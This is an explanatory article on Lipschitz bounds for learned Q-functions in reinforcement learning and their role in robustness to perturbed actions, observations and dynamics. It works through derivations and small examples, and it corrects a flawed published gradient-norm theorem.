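# Lipschitz bounds on learned Q-functions and provable robustness in deep reinforcement learning

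## Q-functions, Lipschitz constants and kinds of perturbation

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. Many agents rely on a neural network, the critic, to estimate how much reward will follow from a given action in a given situation. A Lipschitz bound on the critic limits how fast that estimate can change as the situation or the action changes. Engineers want such limits because sensors are noisy, motors are imprecise and simulators differ from real machines. If a function's output changes by at most L for each unit of change in its input, a disturbance of size ε can shift the output by at most L × ε, whatever its cause. The protection this gives an agent depends on which function the bound covers, how distance is measured, and where the disturbance enters.

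### Value functions and critics

At each step the agent is in a state s, such as the positions and velocities of a robot's joints, and takes an action a, such as a set of motor torques. A policy π is the rule that picks actions from states. After each action, the agent receives a reward r, which is a number, and the environment moves to a new state s′. The dynamics are the rule that produces s′ from s and a, often with some randomness. The return is the weighted sum of all rewards from now on, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of about 0.37.

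Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines two functions on top of this. The value function V^π(s) is the expected return from starting in s and following π. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s, whatever π would have done there, and following π afterwards. Both obey a recursion, the Bellman equation:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q^π(s′, a′) ], with a′ chosen by π in s′.

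In words, the value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. The optimal Q-function, Q∗, is the Q-function of the best possible policy. Its equation replaces the policy's choice in the equation above with the maximum over a′. Murphy illustrates Q∗ with a corridor of three cells between two exits, only one of which gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the best action is worth 1 in the cell beside that exit, 0.9 one cell back and 0.81 two cells back.

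An algorithm can store Q for a corridor in a table. Joint angles and camera images take too many values for a table, so deep reinforcement learning instead fits a neural network Q̂(s, a), called the critic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a primer, calls the critic "a learned measuring instrument".

Nobody has the true Q-values to train it on, since they depend on rewards far in the future. Temporal-difference learning substitutes an estimate. For each recorded transition (s, a, r, s′), the algorithm forms a target

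y = r + γ Q̂(s′, π(s′))

and adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared gap between Q̂(s, a) and y. The target contains the critic's own output at a later state, so the network is, in Murphy's phrase, "chasing its own tail". The usual remedy is to compute y with a frozen or slowly updated copy of the critic. The training loss in *Low-power analogue neural networks with trainable nonlinear connections for continuous control* (2026) has this form. There, as in most continuous-control methods, a separate network called the actor plays the part of π, and training pushes the actor towards actions to which the critic assigns higher values.

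A critic can fit its targets well and still be far from the true Q-function. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) compared the Bellman error, the mismatch between the two sides of the Bellman equation, with the value error, the distance from the true Q^π. At γ = 0.99, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error between about 0.5 and 100. With incomplete data, the Bellman error can be zero while the value error is arbitrarily large. In their smallest example, every reward is zero, so every true value is zero, and the data contain a single transition from one state to another. A critic that assigns the value C to the starting state and C/γ to the next one satisfies the Bellman equation exactly on those data, for any C.

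### Lipschitz constants, gradients and units

A function f is Lipschitz with constant L if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y) for every pair of inputs x and y, where d is some measure of distance. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) defines the constant as the supremum of the ratio of output distance to input distance, which is the smallest L that satisfies the inequality. For a differentiable function on a convex domain (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), this constant equals the largest norm, or length, of the gradient, which is why researchers use "Lipschitz bound" and "gradient bound" almost interchangeably. The gradient norm at one point, or the largest among ten thousand sampled points, is only a lower bound on the constant, because the function may be steeper elsewhere.

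A Lipschitz constant can be global, covering the whole input space, or local, covering a region such as the neighbourhood of the training data. The function x² has the constant 2 on the interval from −1 to 1, 20 on the interval from −10 to 10, and no finite constant on the entire line. In *Explicit Lipschitz Value Estimation Enhances Policy Robustness Against Perturbation*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2024) point out that the walking robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator do not have strictly Lipschitz dynamics, because velocities change discontinuously when a foot makes or breaks contact with the floor. The dynamics are smooth between contacts, and their method relies on that local property.

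The Lipschitz constant also depends on how distance is measured. Take f = 3x₁ + 4x₂. Under straight-line distance, its constant is 5, the length of the gradient (3, 4). If distance means the largest change in any single coordinate, the constant is 7, because both coordinates can change by the full distance at once. If distance means the sum of the absolute changes, the constant is 4. So when a perturbation can shift every sensor by up to ε, the bound should use the sum of the absolute derivatives. The straight-line gradient norm would understate how much the output can change.

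The Lipschitz constant also depends on the units of the state. A slope of 2 per metre is 0.02 per centimetre. With a single position sensor, changing units is harmless, because a perturbation of 0.01 metres becomes 1 centimetre and the slope times the perturbation is still 0.02. But the distance between real state vectors combines metres, radians and metres per second, so rescaling one entry changes which perturbations count as small. Two published constants are comparable only if their inputs and rewards have the same scaling.

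### The true Q-functions and the learned one

Work on Lipschitz bounds deals with three Q-functions: the optimal Q∗, the Q^π of a fixed policy, and the critic Q̂. Their slopes can differ even where their values are nearly equal.

Q∗ and Q^π are both properties of the environment, but smooth rewards and smooth dynamics do more to keep Q∗ smooth. Suppose a robot on a line earns a reward equal to its position, clipped to lie between −1 and 1, and moves one metre left or right at each step. A policy that goes left from negative positions and right from all others has, at γ = 0.9, a value of 9 at position zero and about −9 just to the left of it. The jump is due to the policy, since the optimal policy goes right from both places and its value barely changes between them. In general, the maximum over actions of functions with slope at most L also has slope at most L, as *Adaptive Discretization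 for Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (2019) notes in deriving its results about Q∗. An arbitrary policy need not preserve this bound, so with deterministic dynamics like the robot's, a slope bound for Q^π generally needs an assumption about the policy as well. Random dynamics can make that assumption unnecessary. If rewards are bounded and smooth, and a small change in state or action only slightly changes the probabilities of the next states, averaging over those states smooths out the policy's jumps.

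The published theorems cover different functions. Chen and colleagues prove bounds for the optimal functions V∗ and Q∗, defined by the worst case over a set of possible dynamics. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) argues that Q^π is Lipschitz in the action for a control problem with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise. Neither result assumes a neural network, so neither implies anything about a learned critic. Asadi and colleagues come closer, with a theorem about the function that value iteration computes from a Lipschitz model of the environment. Value iteration applies the Bellman update to every state and action until the values converge. A deep critic is instead trained by gradient steps on sampled transitions, and its behaviour between the samples depends on the network.

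A Lipschitz bound on the true Q-function does not carry over to a learned Q̂ just because their values are close. Adding 0.01 · sin(10,000 a) to a Q-function of a single action variable a changes its value by at most 0.01, yet the added term has slopes of up to 100. Conversely, a network with finite weights and standard layers always has a finite Lipschitz constant, even though the true Q-function may have a jump and therefore no finite constant. The network's constant is finite because each layer has one and the constant of a composition is at most the product of the layers' constants. A bound on Q̂ therefore has to come from the network itself, either by computing it from the weights or by restraining the slope during training, for example with gradient penalties or spectral normalisation. Chen and colleagues add that smoothing the critic makes sense only if the function it is supposed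 to approximate is smooth too.

The slope is also the part of the critic that ordinary training does not fit directly. In *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020) observe that the actor in many continuous-control algorithms uses only the critic's gradient with respect to the action, while the critic's training loss compares values, so the critic learns its gradients only implicitly. They prove that the error in the actor's update direction is at most L_π/(1−γ) times the average norm of the slope error, where L_π is the policy's Lipschitz constant. The size of the value error does not appear in the bound. *Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty* (2025) warns that an aggressive actor may exploit large, spurious gradients in the critic, which makes learning unstable.

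### Why bounded rewards do not bound the slope

If every reward has size at most R_max, every return has size at most R_max + γR_max + γ²R_max + …, which sums to R_max/(1−γ). With rewards of size at most 1 and γ = 0.99, all true values lie between −100 and 100. This bound holds for any dynamics and any policy.

A cap on the value does not limit how abruptly the value changes between nearby states. For example, a robot that stays where it is might receive a reward of 1 at every step if it stands on or beyond a painted line, and 0 otherwise. At γ = 0.99, the value is 100 on the line and 0 just short of it. The value never exceeds 100, but it has no finite Lipschitz constant because the two positions can be arbitrarily close. Replacing the jump with a ramp one millimetre wide gives a finite constant of 100,000 per metre. A limit on the slope does not imply a cap either, since a reward equal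 to position on an endless line has slope 1 and no maximum.

The cap yields a Lipschitz constant under one distance, the 0-1 distance, which is 0 for identical state-action pairs and 1 for all others. *Partial Action Replacement* (2025) uses this distance and derives the constant 2/(1−γ) for Q∗ from rewards of size at most 1. The derivation is correct, but the distance treats a move of a millimetre the same as a move across a room, and the constant is just the width of the value range.

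We can use the cap to test whether a slope bound is informative. In the ramp example, the bound allows a displacement of one centimetre to change the value by 1,000. The bound is true but vacuous, because 1,000 is ten times the whole range of values, which runs from 0 to 100.

### Distances between random outcomes

When the dynamics are random, a small change in state or action changes the probability distribution over next states, so defining "smooth dynamics" requires a distance between distributions. The literature uses total variation distance and Wasserstein distance. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and ranges from 0 to 1. Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, so it has the same units as the state.

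Suppose one simulator always places a robot at 1.00 m after a push and another always places it at 1.01 m. The total variation distance between them is 1, the maximum, because the outcomes never coincide. The Wasserstein distance is 0.01 m. Now suppose the simulators agree except that, in one run out of a hundred, the second throws the robot 50 m further. The total variation distance drops to 0.01 and the Wasserstein distance rises to 0.5 m. Asadi and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein distance because it depends on how far apart the outcomes are, as the first case shows.

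A change in dynamics alters the expected next value by at most the Wasserstein distance times the Lipschitz constant of V, or by at most the total variation distance times the range of V. *Adaptive Discretization for Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* proves that Q∗ is Lipschitz under a Lipschitz condition on the dynamics in either distance, with different constants. The total variation condition only requires V to be bounded, but it excludes most deterministic systems, because nearby inputs that lead to distinct next states give distributions at total variation distance 1.

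### Perturbed actions, perturbed observations, disturbed states

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of more than sixty test tasks for robust reinforcement learning. It groups disruptions by where they enter the loop between agent and environment. A wheeled robot driving half a metre from the edge of a loading dock can face every kind.

- **Perturbed action.** The policy commands a turn of 5 degrees and a worn linkage delivers 7. The robot's position and its sensor reading are both correct. The loss is the difference between Q(s, a) and Q(s, a + δ), so the slope that matters is the one in the action.
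- **Observation perturbation.** The range sensor reports 0.6 m when the true distance is 0.5 m. The robot has not moved, but the policy picks an action suited to 0.6 m and the robot carries it out at 0.5 m. The loss is the difference between Q(s, π(s)) and Q(s, π(s + δ)).
- **State disturbance.** A forklift nudges the robot to 0.4 m from the edge, and the sensor correctly reports 0.4 m. The robot's prospects really have changed, from V(s) to V(s + δ), even if it responds perfectly.

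Papers most often confuse the last two, because both are written as adding δ to the state. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, makes the same distinction as the robot example: altered observations change only what the policy perceives, while altered dynamics change the system's next state. A small difference between Q(s, a) and Q(s + δ, a) means that action a has similar value in two places where the robot might be. With a faulty sensor, the robot is in only one of those places, and the harm depends on how much the policy's action changes and how much that change lowers the return.

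State disturbances also cover errors in a simulator. Chen and colleagues define a set of possible dynamics that contains every transition function whose next state is within ε of the nominal one for every state and action. A heavier payload or a slippery floor belongs to this set if it never moves the next state by more than ε. Unlike the forklift's single nudge, it acts at every step. The environment changes in *Robust Gymnasium* are broader, including wind, altered friction and a robot whose torso grows from 0.3 to 0.5 in length, and they may move the next state by more than a small ε.

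Gu and colleagues also distinguish random from adversarial disturbances. A Lipschitz bound limits the change in output to L × ε for any perturbation of size up to ε, whether random or adversarial. Gaussian sensor noise has no maximum size, so under such noise this limit holds only with some probability.

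## Bounds derived from smooth rewards and smooth dynamics

The standard Lipschitz bound for a true Q-function comes from comparing two runs of the same agent that start from slightly different state-action pairs. If there are limits on how fast the runs can drift apart and how quickly the reward can change with the state and action, then the difference between their returns is also limited. Over an infinite horizon, this bound is finite only if discounting shrinks future rewards faster than the runs can drift apart.

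### The derivation for deterministic dynamics

Let the dynamics be s′ = f(s, a), without randomness, and let the policy be a = μ(s). The derivation uses three constants:

- δ is the largest gradient norm of the reward r(s, a).
- A is the largest norm of the Jacobian of f, the matrix of its derivatives in state and action. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector.
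- B is the largest norm of the Jacobian of μ.

The distance between two state-action pairs is the Euclidean distance between their concatenated vectors. Suppose two runs start a distance d apart.

1. After one step, their states differ by at most A·d.
2. The policy picks the next actions from those states, so the actions differ by at most B·A·d.
3. By Pythagoras, the new pairs are at most √((Ad)² + (ABd)²) apart, which equals A√(1+B²)·d. The expansion factor is therefore ρ = A√(1+B²).
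4. After t steps the pairs are at most ρᵗ·d apart, so the rewards differ by at most δρᵗ·d, and by at most δ(γρ)ᵗ·d after discounting.

Steps 1 to 3 are the chain rule for derivatives, written out for one pass through the dynamics and the policy. The triangle inequality then says that the returns differ by no more than the sum of the differences in reward. With H steps left, the slope of Q is at most

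δ(1 + γρ + … + (γρ)^(H−1)) = δ(1 − (γρ)^H)/(1 − γρ).

When γρ = 1, every term equals δ and the sum is δH. When γρ is below 1, the sum stays below δ/(1−γρ) for every H, so this is the infinite-horizon bound. When γρ is above 1, the bound is still finite for any finite H, but it grows exponentially with H and the infinite-horizon formula no longer applies. The true slope is infinite in some of these systems but small in others, including the example below.

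The argument also works with Lipschitz constants in place of gradient norms, which allows rewards with a kink, such as −|s|. It fails if the policy is discontinuous, because B is then infinite.

The condition γρ < 1 is restrictive because, at γ = 0.99, the dynamics and policy together can stretch a difference by only about 1% per step. In many simulated robots, the next position is the current position plus velocity times the time step, which alone puts A above 1. Even if A were exactly 1, B would have to stay below about 0.14, so a one-unit change in the state could change the action by at most about 0.14 units.

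### A one-dimensional example

One example is a cart on a line whose target is at zero. Its dynamics are s′ = 0.9s + 0.1a, its policy is μ(s) = −0.5s, its reward is r = −|s| and γ = 0.99. With no action, the cart covers a tenth of the remaining distance to the target at each step. With the policy, it approaches a little faster.

The true functions are easy to find. Putting the policy into the dynamics gives s′ = 0.85s, so the value is −|s| · (1 + 0.99·0.85 + …) = −6.31|s|. One Bellman update then gives

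Q(s, a) = −|s| − 6.25 · |0.9s + 0.1a|.

Its steepest slope is 1 + 0.9 · 6.25 ≈ 6.62 in the state and 0.62 in the action.

The bound uses δ = 1, A = √(0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.906 and B = 0.5, which give ρ ≈ 1.012 and γρ ≈ 1.002. The condition γρ < 1 fails by about 0.2%, so this method gives no infinite-horizon bound. The finite-horizon formula gives about 112 for 100 steps and about 3,900 for 1,000 steps, while the true state slope is 6.62 at both horizons.

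If states and actions are restricted to the range from −1 to 1, the cart never leaves that range, and every return over 100 steps lies between about −63 and 0. A slope of 112 is then vacuous for any two state-action pairs more than 0.57 apart. Over 1,000 steps the returns span about 100, so the corresponding bound is vacuous beyond a distance of 0.026.

Part of the excess arises because B omits the sign of the policy. The action changes by half as much as the state, in the opposite direction, and B gives only the factor of one half. In the real system, the push cancels some of the difference between the two runs, which lowers the state's own factor from 0.9 to 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85. The policy μ(s) = +0.5s, which pushes the cart away from the target, has the same A, B and ρ.

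The sign is only part of the explanation, because even that bad policy has a Q-function with a state slope of only about 16. The bound also multiplies two worst cases that cannot occur together. The dynamics scale a difference by the full 0.906 only if the actions differ by a ninth as much as the states, but after the first step the policy makes the actions differ by half as much as the states. Even with the unfavourable sign, the difference between the states is then multiplied by 0.95 at each step, whereas the bound allows for 1.012.

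As a result, the bound ranks policies wrongly. Feedback lowers the true state slope here but raises the bound. Suppose the agent stops steering and always outputs a = 0. Then B = 0, γρ falls to 0.896, and there is now an infinite-horizon bound of 9.7. But the true state slope rises from 6.62 to 9.17, because only the cart's own drift now corrects the differences.

### Random dynamics

When the dynamics are random, we have to compare distributions of next states. The transitions have Lipschitz constant L_P if moving the state-action pair by a distance d moves the distribution of next states by a Wasserstein distance of at most L_P·d. Let L_r be the Lipschitz constant of the reward. Many of the papers use the taxicab distance between state-action pairs, which is the state distance plus the action distance.

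If a value function V has Lipschitz constant at most L_V, one Bellman update produces a Q-function with Lipschitz constant at most L_r + γL_P·L_V, where L_r and L_P are the Lipschitz constants of the reward and the dynamics and γ is the discount factor. This holds because moving the state-action pair by a distance d changes the reward by at most L_r·d and the expected next value by at most L_V·L_P·d, and the update multiplies the expected next value by γ.

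To repeat the update, we need the slope of the next V. For the optimal functions, V is the maximum of Q over actions and so no steeper than Q, because the agent in one state can always copy the best action from the neighbouring state. The policy drops out. Starting from V = 0, the slopes obey L₁ = L_r and Lₙ₊₁ = L_r + γL_P·Lₙ. If γL_P < 1, they converge to

L_r / (1 − γL_P).

A fixed policy does not have this freedom. Moving the state by d also moves the action by up to L_π·d, where L_π is the policy's Lipschitz constant, so V can be steeper than Q by a factor of 1 + L_π. The same recursion then leads to

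L_r / (1 − γL_P(1 + L_π)), provided γL_P(1 + L_π) < 1.

*Lipschitz MDPs*, a set of lecture notes updated in March 2026, proves both forms line by line and applies the optimal form to a shop's inventory. Each unit costs 1 to buy, 2 per period to store and 5 per period when it is missing. Demand is random with mean 1, and γ = 0.9. An extra unit in stock today is still an extra unit tomorrow whatever the demand, so L_P = 1. The cost function has L_r = 1 + 5 = 6, so the bound is 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60. The true constant is 20, because a shop with a very large stock pays 2 per period to store one more unit for a very long time, and the discounted total approaches 2/(1 − 0.9). When stock is short, an extra unit only saves the shop the purchase price of 1. The bound is three times too large because it counts the purchase price and the shortage cost in every period.

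For finite horizons without discounting, *Adaptive Discretization for Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* proves that the optimal Q-function at step h of H has a Lipschitz constant of at most L₁(1 + L₂ + … + L₂^(H−h)), where L₁ and L₂ are the Lipschitz constants of the reward and the transitions. This is the geometric sum from the deterministic derivation, with γ = 1 and L₂ in place of ρ. When the transitions' constant is measured in total variation distance, the paper's bound is the reward's constant plus 2H times the transitions' constant. This bound grows only linearly with the horizon because rewards between 0 and 1 cap the value at H, so the differences cannot compound.

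In continuous time, the condition becomes λ > K, where a reward at time t has weight e^(−λt) and K is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. Two runs separate no faster than e^(Kt), so the discounting keeps the total difference in reward finite. *On the Stability of Lipschitz Continuous Control Problems* (Cho and Kim, 2024) proves this for agents whose action can change only at a limited speed L. The bound on the Q-function's slope in the state does not depend on L. The slope in the starting action is at most a constant divided by L, because an agent that can change its action quickly loses little by starting with a bad one.

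### Who proved what

The result for optimal values came before the one for fixed policies. *Lipschitz Continuity of Value Functions in Markovian Decision Processes* (Hinderer, 2005) treats problems in which the set of allowed actions depends on the state. The best action in a neighbouring state may then not be allowed, and the agent has to take the nearest allowed one instead. Hinderer uses the Hausdorff distance, which is the farthest that any point of either set lies from the other set, to measure how much the allowed set changes between states. Hinderer had presented part of the work at a conference in Atlanta in June 1995.

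Rachelson and Lagoudakis (2010) proved the form with 1 + L_π in *On the Locality of Action Domination in Sequential Decision Making*. Their Theorem 1 assumes that the reward, the transitions and a stationary policy have Lipschitz constants L_r, L_p and L_π, all under the taxicab distance. If γL_p(1 + L_π) < 1, then Q^π is Lipschitz with constant L_r/(1 − γL_p(1 + L_π)). They wanted this constant to work out how far around a state its best action remains the best.

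The proof shows only that the Lipschitz bounds on the n-step Q-functions converge. The theorem holds for Q^π because bounded rewards guarantee that the n-step Q-functions converge to Q^π at every point, and a pointwise limit of functions with slope at most L also has slope at most L. Rachelson and Lagoudakis also note that Q^π may still be Lipschitz when the condition fails, and that a constant obtained directly from the Q-function is probably better in practice.

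Pirotta, Restelli and Bascetta (2015), in *Policy gradient in Lipschitz Markov Decision Processes*, restate the theorem as their Lemma 1 and credit it to Rachelson and Lagoudakis. They allow stochastic policies, with L_π measured in Wasserstein distance, and the lemma gives V^π the Lipschitz constant L_Q(1 + L_π), where L_Q is the constant of Q^π. They use the lemma to choose step sizes that guarantee an improvement with each policy update. A footnote compares it with Hinderer's Theorem 4.1a, which is similar but concerns the optimal value function and has the constant of the allowed action set in place of L_π.

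The theorem of Asadi and colleagues on value iteration gives a bound of the optimal form, L_r/(1 − γL_P), for changes in the state at a fixed action. It also covers updates that replace the maximum over actions with the mean or with an ε-greedy mixture, which usually takes the best action and sometimes a random one. The proof requires an operation that never enlarges differences between action values, so the theorem does not cover the Boltzmann softmax, which averages the action values with weights that grow exponentially with value. The Lipschitz constant they derive for the softmax grows with the number of actions and the size of the values.

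*DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses Lipschitz value functions to show that a learned, compressed model of an environment gives accurate values. It assumes that L_P < 1/γ. The paper calls this assumption "relatively strong" and notes that it is unnecessary when episodes end after a finite time. Lemma 1 shows that, under this assumption, the value functions of the optimal policy and of every policy that ignores the state have Lipschitz constant L_r/(1 − γL_P).

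The formula has changed little in later work. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) derives it for the optimal Q-function at every moment in an environment that changes over time. *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) obtains the same recursion and limit for an agent that minimises a measure of risk instead of an expected cost. The recursion still holds because these risk measures, like the average, never enlarge the largest difference between two cost functions.

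### Constants that take account of feedback

The theorem of Rachelson and Lagoudakis gives a looser bound for the cart than the chain rule does. Under the taxicab distance, L_P = 0.9 and L_π = 0.5, so the factor per step is 0.99 · 0.9 · 1.5 ≈ 1.34. Over 100 steps the bound reaches about 12 trillion, compared with 112 for the chain-rule bound, which uses straight-line distance. The two bounds differ only in how they add the change in the action to the change in the state.

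Much of the loss comes from using one constant for both inputs of the dynamics. The cart's next state responds strongly to the present state (0.9) and weakly to the action (0.1), but L_P has to cover both and is therefore 0.9. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, keep the constants apart. With superscripts s and a for state and action, their bound on the slope of V^π is

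(L_r^s + L_π·L_r^a) / (1 − γ(L_P^s + L_π·L_P^a)).

The policy's slope now multiplies only the action's small effect. For the cart, the sum in the denominator is 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.95, which is the true factor for the policy that pushes the cart the wrong way.

A constant for the closed loop, the system obtained by putting the policy into the dynamics (here s′ = 0.85s), accounts for the sign, which is all that is still missing. Lemma 1 of Gelada and colleagues also includes this version, with the constants of the closed-loop reward and transitions in place of L_r and L_P. The table compares the bounds for the cart. Its last row covers the optimal policy, which reaches the target in one step with a = −9s if nothing limits the action.

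| Bound | Function | Factor per step | Infinite-horizon bound | True slope in the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain rule, δ/(1 − γρ) | Q^μ | 1.002 | none | 6.62 |
| Rachelson and Lagoudakis | Q^μ | 1.34 | none | 6.62 |
| Dann and colleagues | V^μ | 0.94 | 16.8 | 6.31 |
| Gelada and colleagues, closed loop | V^μ | 0.84 | 6.31 | 6.31 |
| Asadi and colleagues | Q∗ | 0.89 | 9.17 | 1.89 |

The closed-loop bound is exact for V^μ but wrong for Q^μ, which the lemma as worded also covers. It would cap the state slope of Q^μ at 6.31, but the true slope is 6.62. Q^μ holds the first action fixed while the state varies, so the first step has no feedback. One more Bellman update corrects the bound. The slope of Q^μ is at most L_r plus γL_P times the slope of V^μ, which gives 1 + 0.891 · 6.31 = 6.62, the exact value.

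The bound of 9.17 for Q∗ is well above the true slope of 1.89, but it exactly equals the slope of the Q-function for the policy that always outputs zero. The lemma of Gelada and colleagues gives both policies the same bound, so that bound cannot be lower than 9.17. A tighter bound for Q∗ has to use information about the policy.

The chain-rule bound also depends on the units of the action. If one new unit of action equals two old ones, the cart's dynamics become s′ = 0.9s + 0.2a and its policy becomes μ(s) = −0.25s. The physical system is the same, but γρ drops from 1.002 to 0.941, so the bound now exists for an infinite horizon and equals 16.9. A value of γρ just above 1 may therefore reflect only the choice of units. Dann and colleagues' formula avoids this problem because the product L_π·L_P^a stays the same when the action changes units.

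With more than one state variable, even the closed-loop constant can overstate how much differences grow over many steps, because the bound multiplies the worst case of each step. Suppose the closed loop is x′ = 0.5x + 2y and y′ = 0.5y. A single step can lengthen a difference by a factor of 2.12, which compounds to about 1,800 over ten steps, but ten steps actually shrink every difference to less than 4% of its original size. The large stretch happens when a difference in y passes into x, and a difference in x then halves at every step. Measuring y in units a hundred times smaller reduces the one-step factor to 0.51 and makes the bound finite at any discount factor. However, the limit on the slope in y becomes looser, because the slope per old unit of y can be a hundred times the slope per new unit.

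Finding such units, or the closed-loop constant itself, requires knowing how the dynamics respond to the policy, and separate bounds on f and μ do not provide that information. Gelada and colleagues note that little work has studied which policies have Lipschitz value functions, and that a more general framework is still lacking.

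## Published gradient-norm theorems for deep critics, checked on small examples

Three papers on deep reinforcement learning each present a theorem about the slope of a Q-function and use it to justify limiting slopes during training. Like the derivation for deterministic dynamics above, all three follow a small change through later steps and add up its effects on the reward. Each theorem fails on at least one system simple enough to solve by hand.

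### The bound of Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis

Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, study agents that receive no reward from the environment and learn by copying an expert. A discriminator network learns to tell the agent's state-action pairs from the expert's, and the agent earns more reward for pairs that look more like the expert's. In their experiments, the agent learned well only with a gradient penalty on the discriminator. As part of their explanation, they prove theorems that use a bound on the slope of any reward function to bound the slope of the Q-function.

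The setting is that of the deterministic derivation above, with δ again limiting the reward's gradient norm and with f, μ and r all differentiable. A and B again bound the Jacobians of f and μ, but in the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is never smaller than the matrix norm used earlier. The argument has three stages:

- **Lemma 6.1** covers a single step. It compares the gradient of a later reward with respect to the present state-action pair with the gradient of the same reward with respect to the next pair. According to the lemma, the squared norm grows by a factor of at most C = A²·max(1, B²).
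- **Theorem 6.2** applies the lemma k times. The reward k steps ahead then has a gradient norm of at most δ·C^(k/2) with respect to the present pair.
- **Theorem 6.3** adds up the discounted rewards over the T − t steps that remain. If γ²C is not 1, the result is

‖∇Q‖ ≤ δ · √( (1 − (γ²C)^(T−t)) / (1 − γ²C) ).

If γ²C = 1, the bound is δ√(T−t). Corollary 6.3.1 extends the result to an infinite horizon when γ²C < 1, with the bound δ/√(1 − γ²C).

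This looks much like the earlier bound δ/(1 − γρ), with √C in place of the expansion factor ρ, but the whole denominator is under a square root, which makes the bound far smaller when γ is close to 1.

### The error in the sum

The gradient of Q is a sum of discounted reward gradients, one for each future step. Equation 52 of the proof bounds the squared norm of this sum by the sum of the squared norms, citing the triangle inequality. But the triangle inequality holds for norms, not for their squares. For two vectors, ‖x + y‖² = ‖x‖² + 2x·y + ‖y‖², and the middle term is positive whenever x and y point in similar directions. With x = y = 1, the squared norm of the sum is 4, while the sum of the squared norms is 2.

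The step would be valid if the gradients of different rewards were at right angles or pointed against each other. But in control tasks they often point the same way, because a robot that is closer to its target now will usually still be closer a moment later.

In an extreme case, a cart has locked brakes, so its dynamics are f(s, a) = s. Its policy is constant and its reward is r = δs. All the assumptions hold, with A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1. Every future reward equals the present one, so Q = δs/(1 − γ), which has slope 100δ at γ = 0.99. The corollary gives δ/√(1 − 0.9801), or about 7.1δ. The table shows the same comparison for finite horizons.

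| Steps left | Bound in Theorem 6.3 | True slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00δ | 1.00δ |
| 2 | 1.41δ | 1.99δ |
| 10 | 3.02δ | 9.56δ |
| 100 | 6.60δ | 63.4δ |
| Infinite | 7.09δ | 100δ |

The theorem is already wrong with two steps left. At an infinite horizon, the true slope is √((1+γ)/(1−γ)) times the bound, or about 14 times at γ = 0.99 and 45 times at γ = 0.999. The example also works with more than one state variable, because adding variables that reset to zero at every step leaves A at 1. The earlier bound δ/(1 − γρ) is exact here, because ρ = 1.

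The theorem also fails for the steered cart from the previous section, with s′ = 0.9s + 0.1a, μ(s) = −0.5s and r = −|s|. There C = 0.82 and γ²C is about 0.80, so the corollary applies and gives an upper bound of 2.26 on the gradient norm, but the true norm is 6.65.

Lemma 6.1 contains the same mistake. A change in the state affects the next reward both directly and through the policy's next action, and the proof again adds the squares of the two effects. With f(s, a) = s, μ(s) = s and r = δ(s + a)/√2, the reward has gradient norm δ and A, B and C are all 1, so the lemma bounds the next reward's gradient norm by δ. But the next action equals the state, so the next reward is √2·δs, whose gradient norm is √2·δ.

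Both errors remain in the journal version, *Lipschitzness is all you need to tame off-policy generative adversarial imitation learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2022). It renumbers the results as Lemma 1, Theorems 1 and 2, and Corollary 1, and labels both faulty steps "triangular inequality".

### What survives the correction

With these repairs, the lemma gives the bound derived in the previous section. The factor C becomes A²(1 + B²), which is ρ², and the sum of norms replaces the square root of the sum of squares. Limits on the slopes of the reward, the dynamics and the policy still limit the slope of the true Q-function, under the conditions given there. The corrected bound also shows the growth of differences from step to step that Blondé and colleagues call "compounding variations".

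The correction changes the condition for an infinite-horizon bound only slightly. The published condition amounts to γA·max(1, B) < 1, and the corrected one to γA√(1+B²) < 1. The two are identical for a constant policy, and their left sides differ by at most a factor of √2, at B = 1. Any system with γ²C below 0.5 therefore satisfies both.

The true slope of Q can be unbounded in systems that satisfy only the published condition. An example is f(s, a) = (s + a)/√2 with μ(s) = s and r = δ(s + a)/√2. A, B and C are again 1, so at γ = 0.99 the corollary bounds the slope by 7.1δ. But the dynamics and the policy together multiply the state by √2 at every step. The reward ten steps ahead therefore has a gradient norm of 32δ, whereas the bound in Theorem 6.2 is δ. Over ten steps the slope of Q is about 70δ, and it grows without limit as the horizon lengthens.

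The published bound has the wrong constants and grows too slowly with the horizon. When γ²C = 1, it grows with the square root of the number of steps, but the true slope can grow in proportion to the number of steps. Over 100 steps, the slope can therefore be 100δ, while the theorem allows at most 10δ.

Blondé and colleagues also conclude that if the reward varies at a rate of at least δ, then Q varies at a rate of at least δ/√(1 − γ²C). An upper bound cannot imply this lower bound. Suppose the state changes sign at every step, so that f(s, a) = −s, and the reward is again δs. Then Q = δs/(1 + γ). When γ is close to 1, successive rewards nearly cancel, and the slope of Q is about half that of the reward.

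### From the theorem to a trained critic

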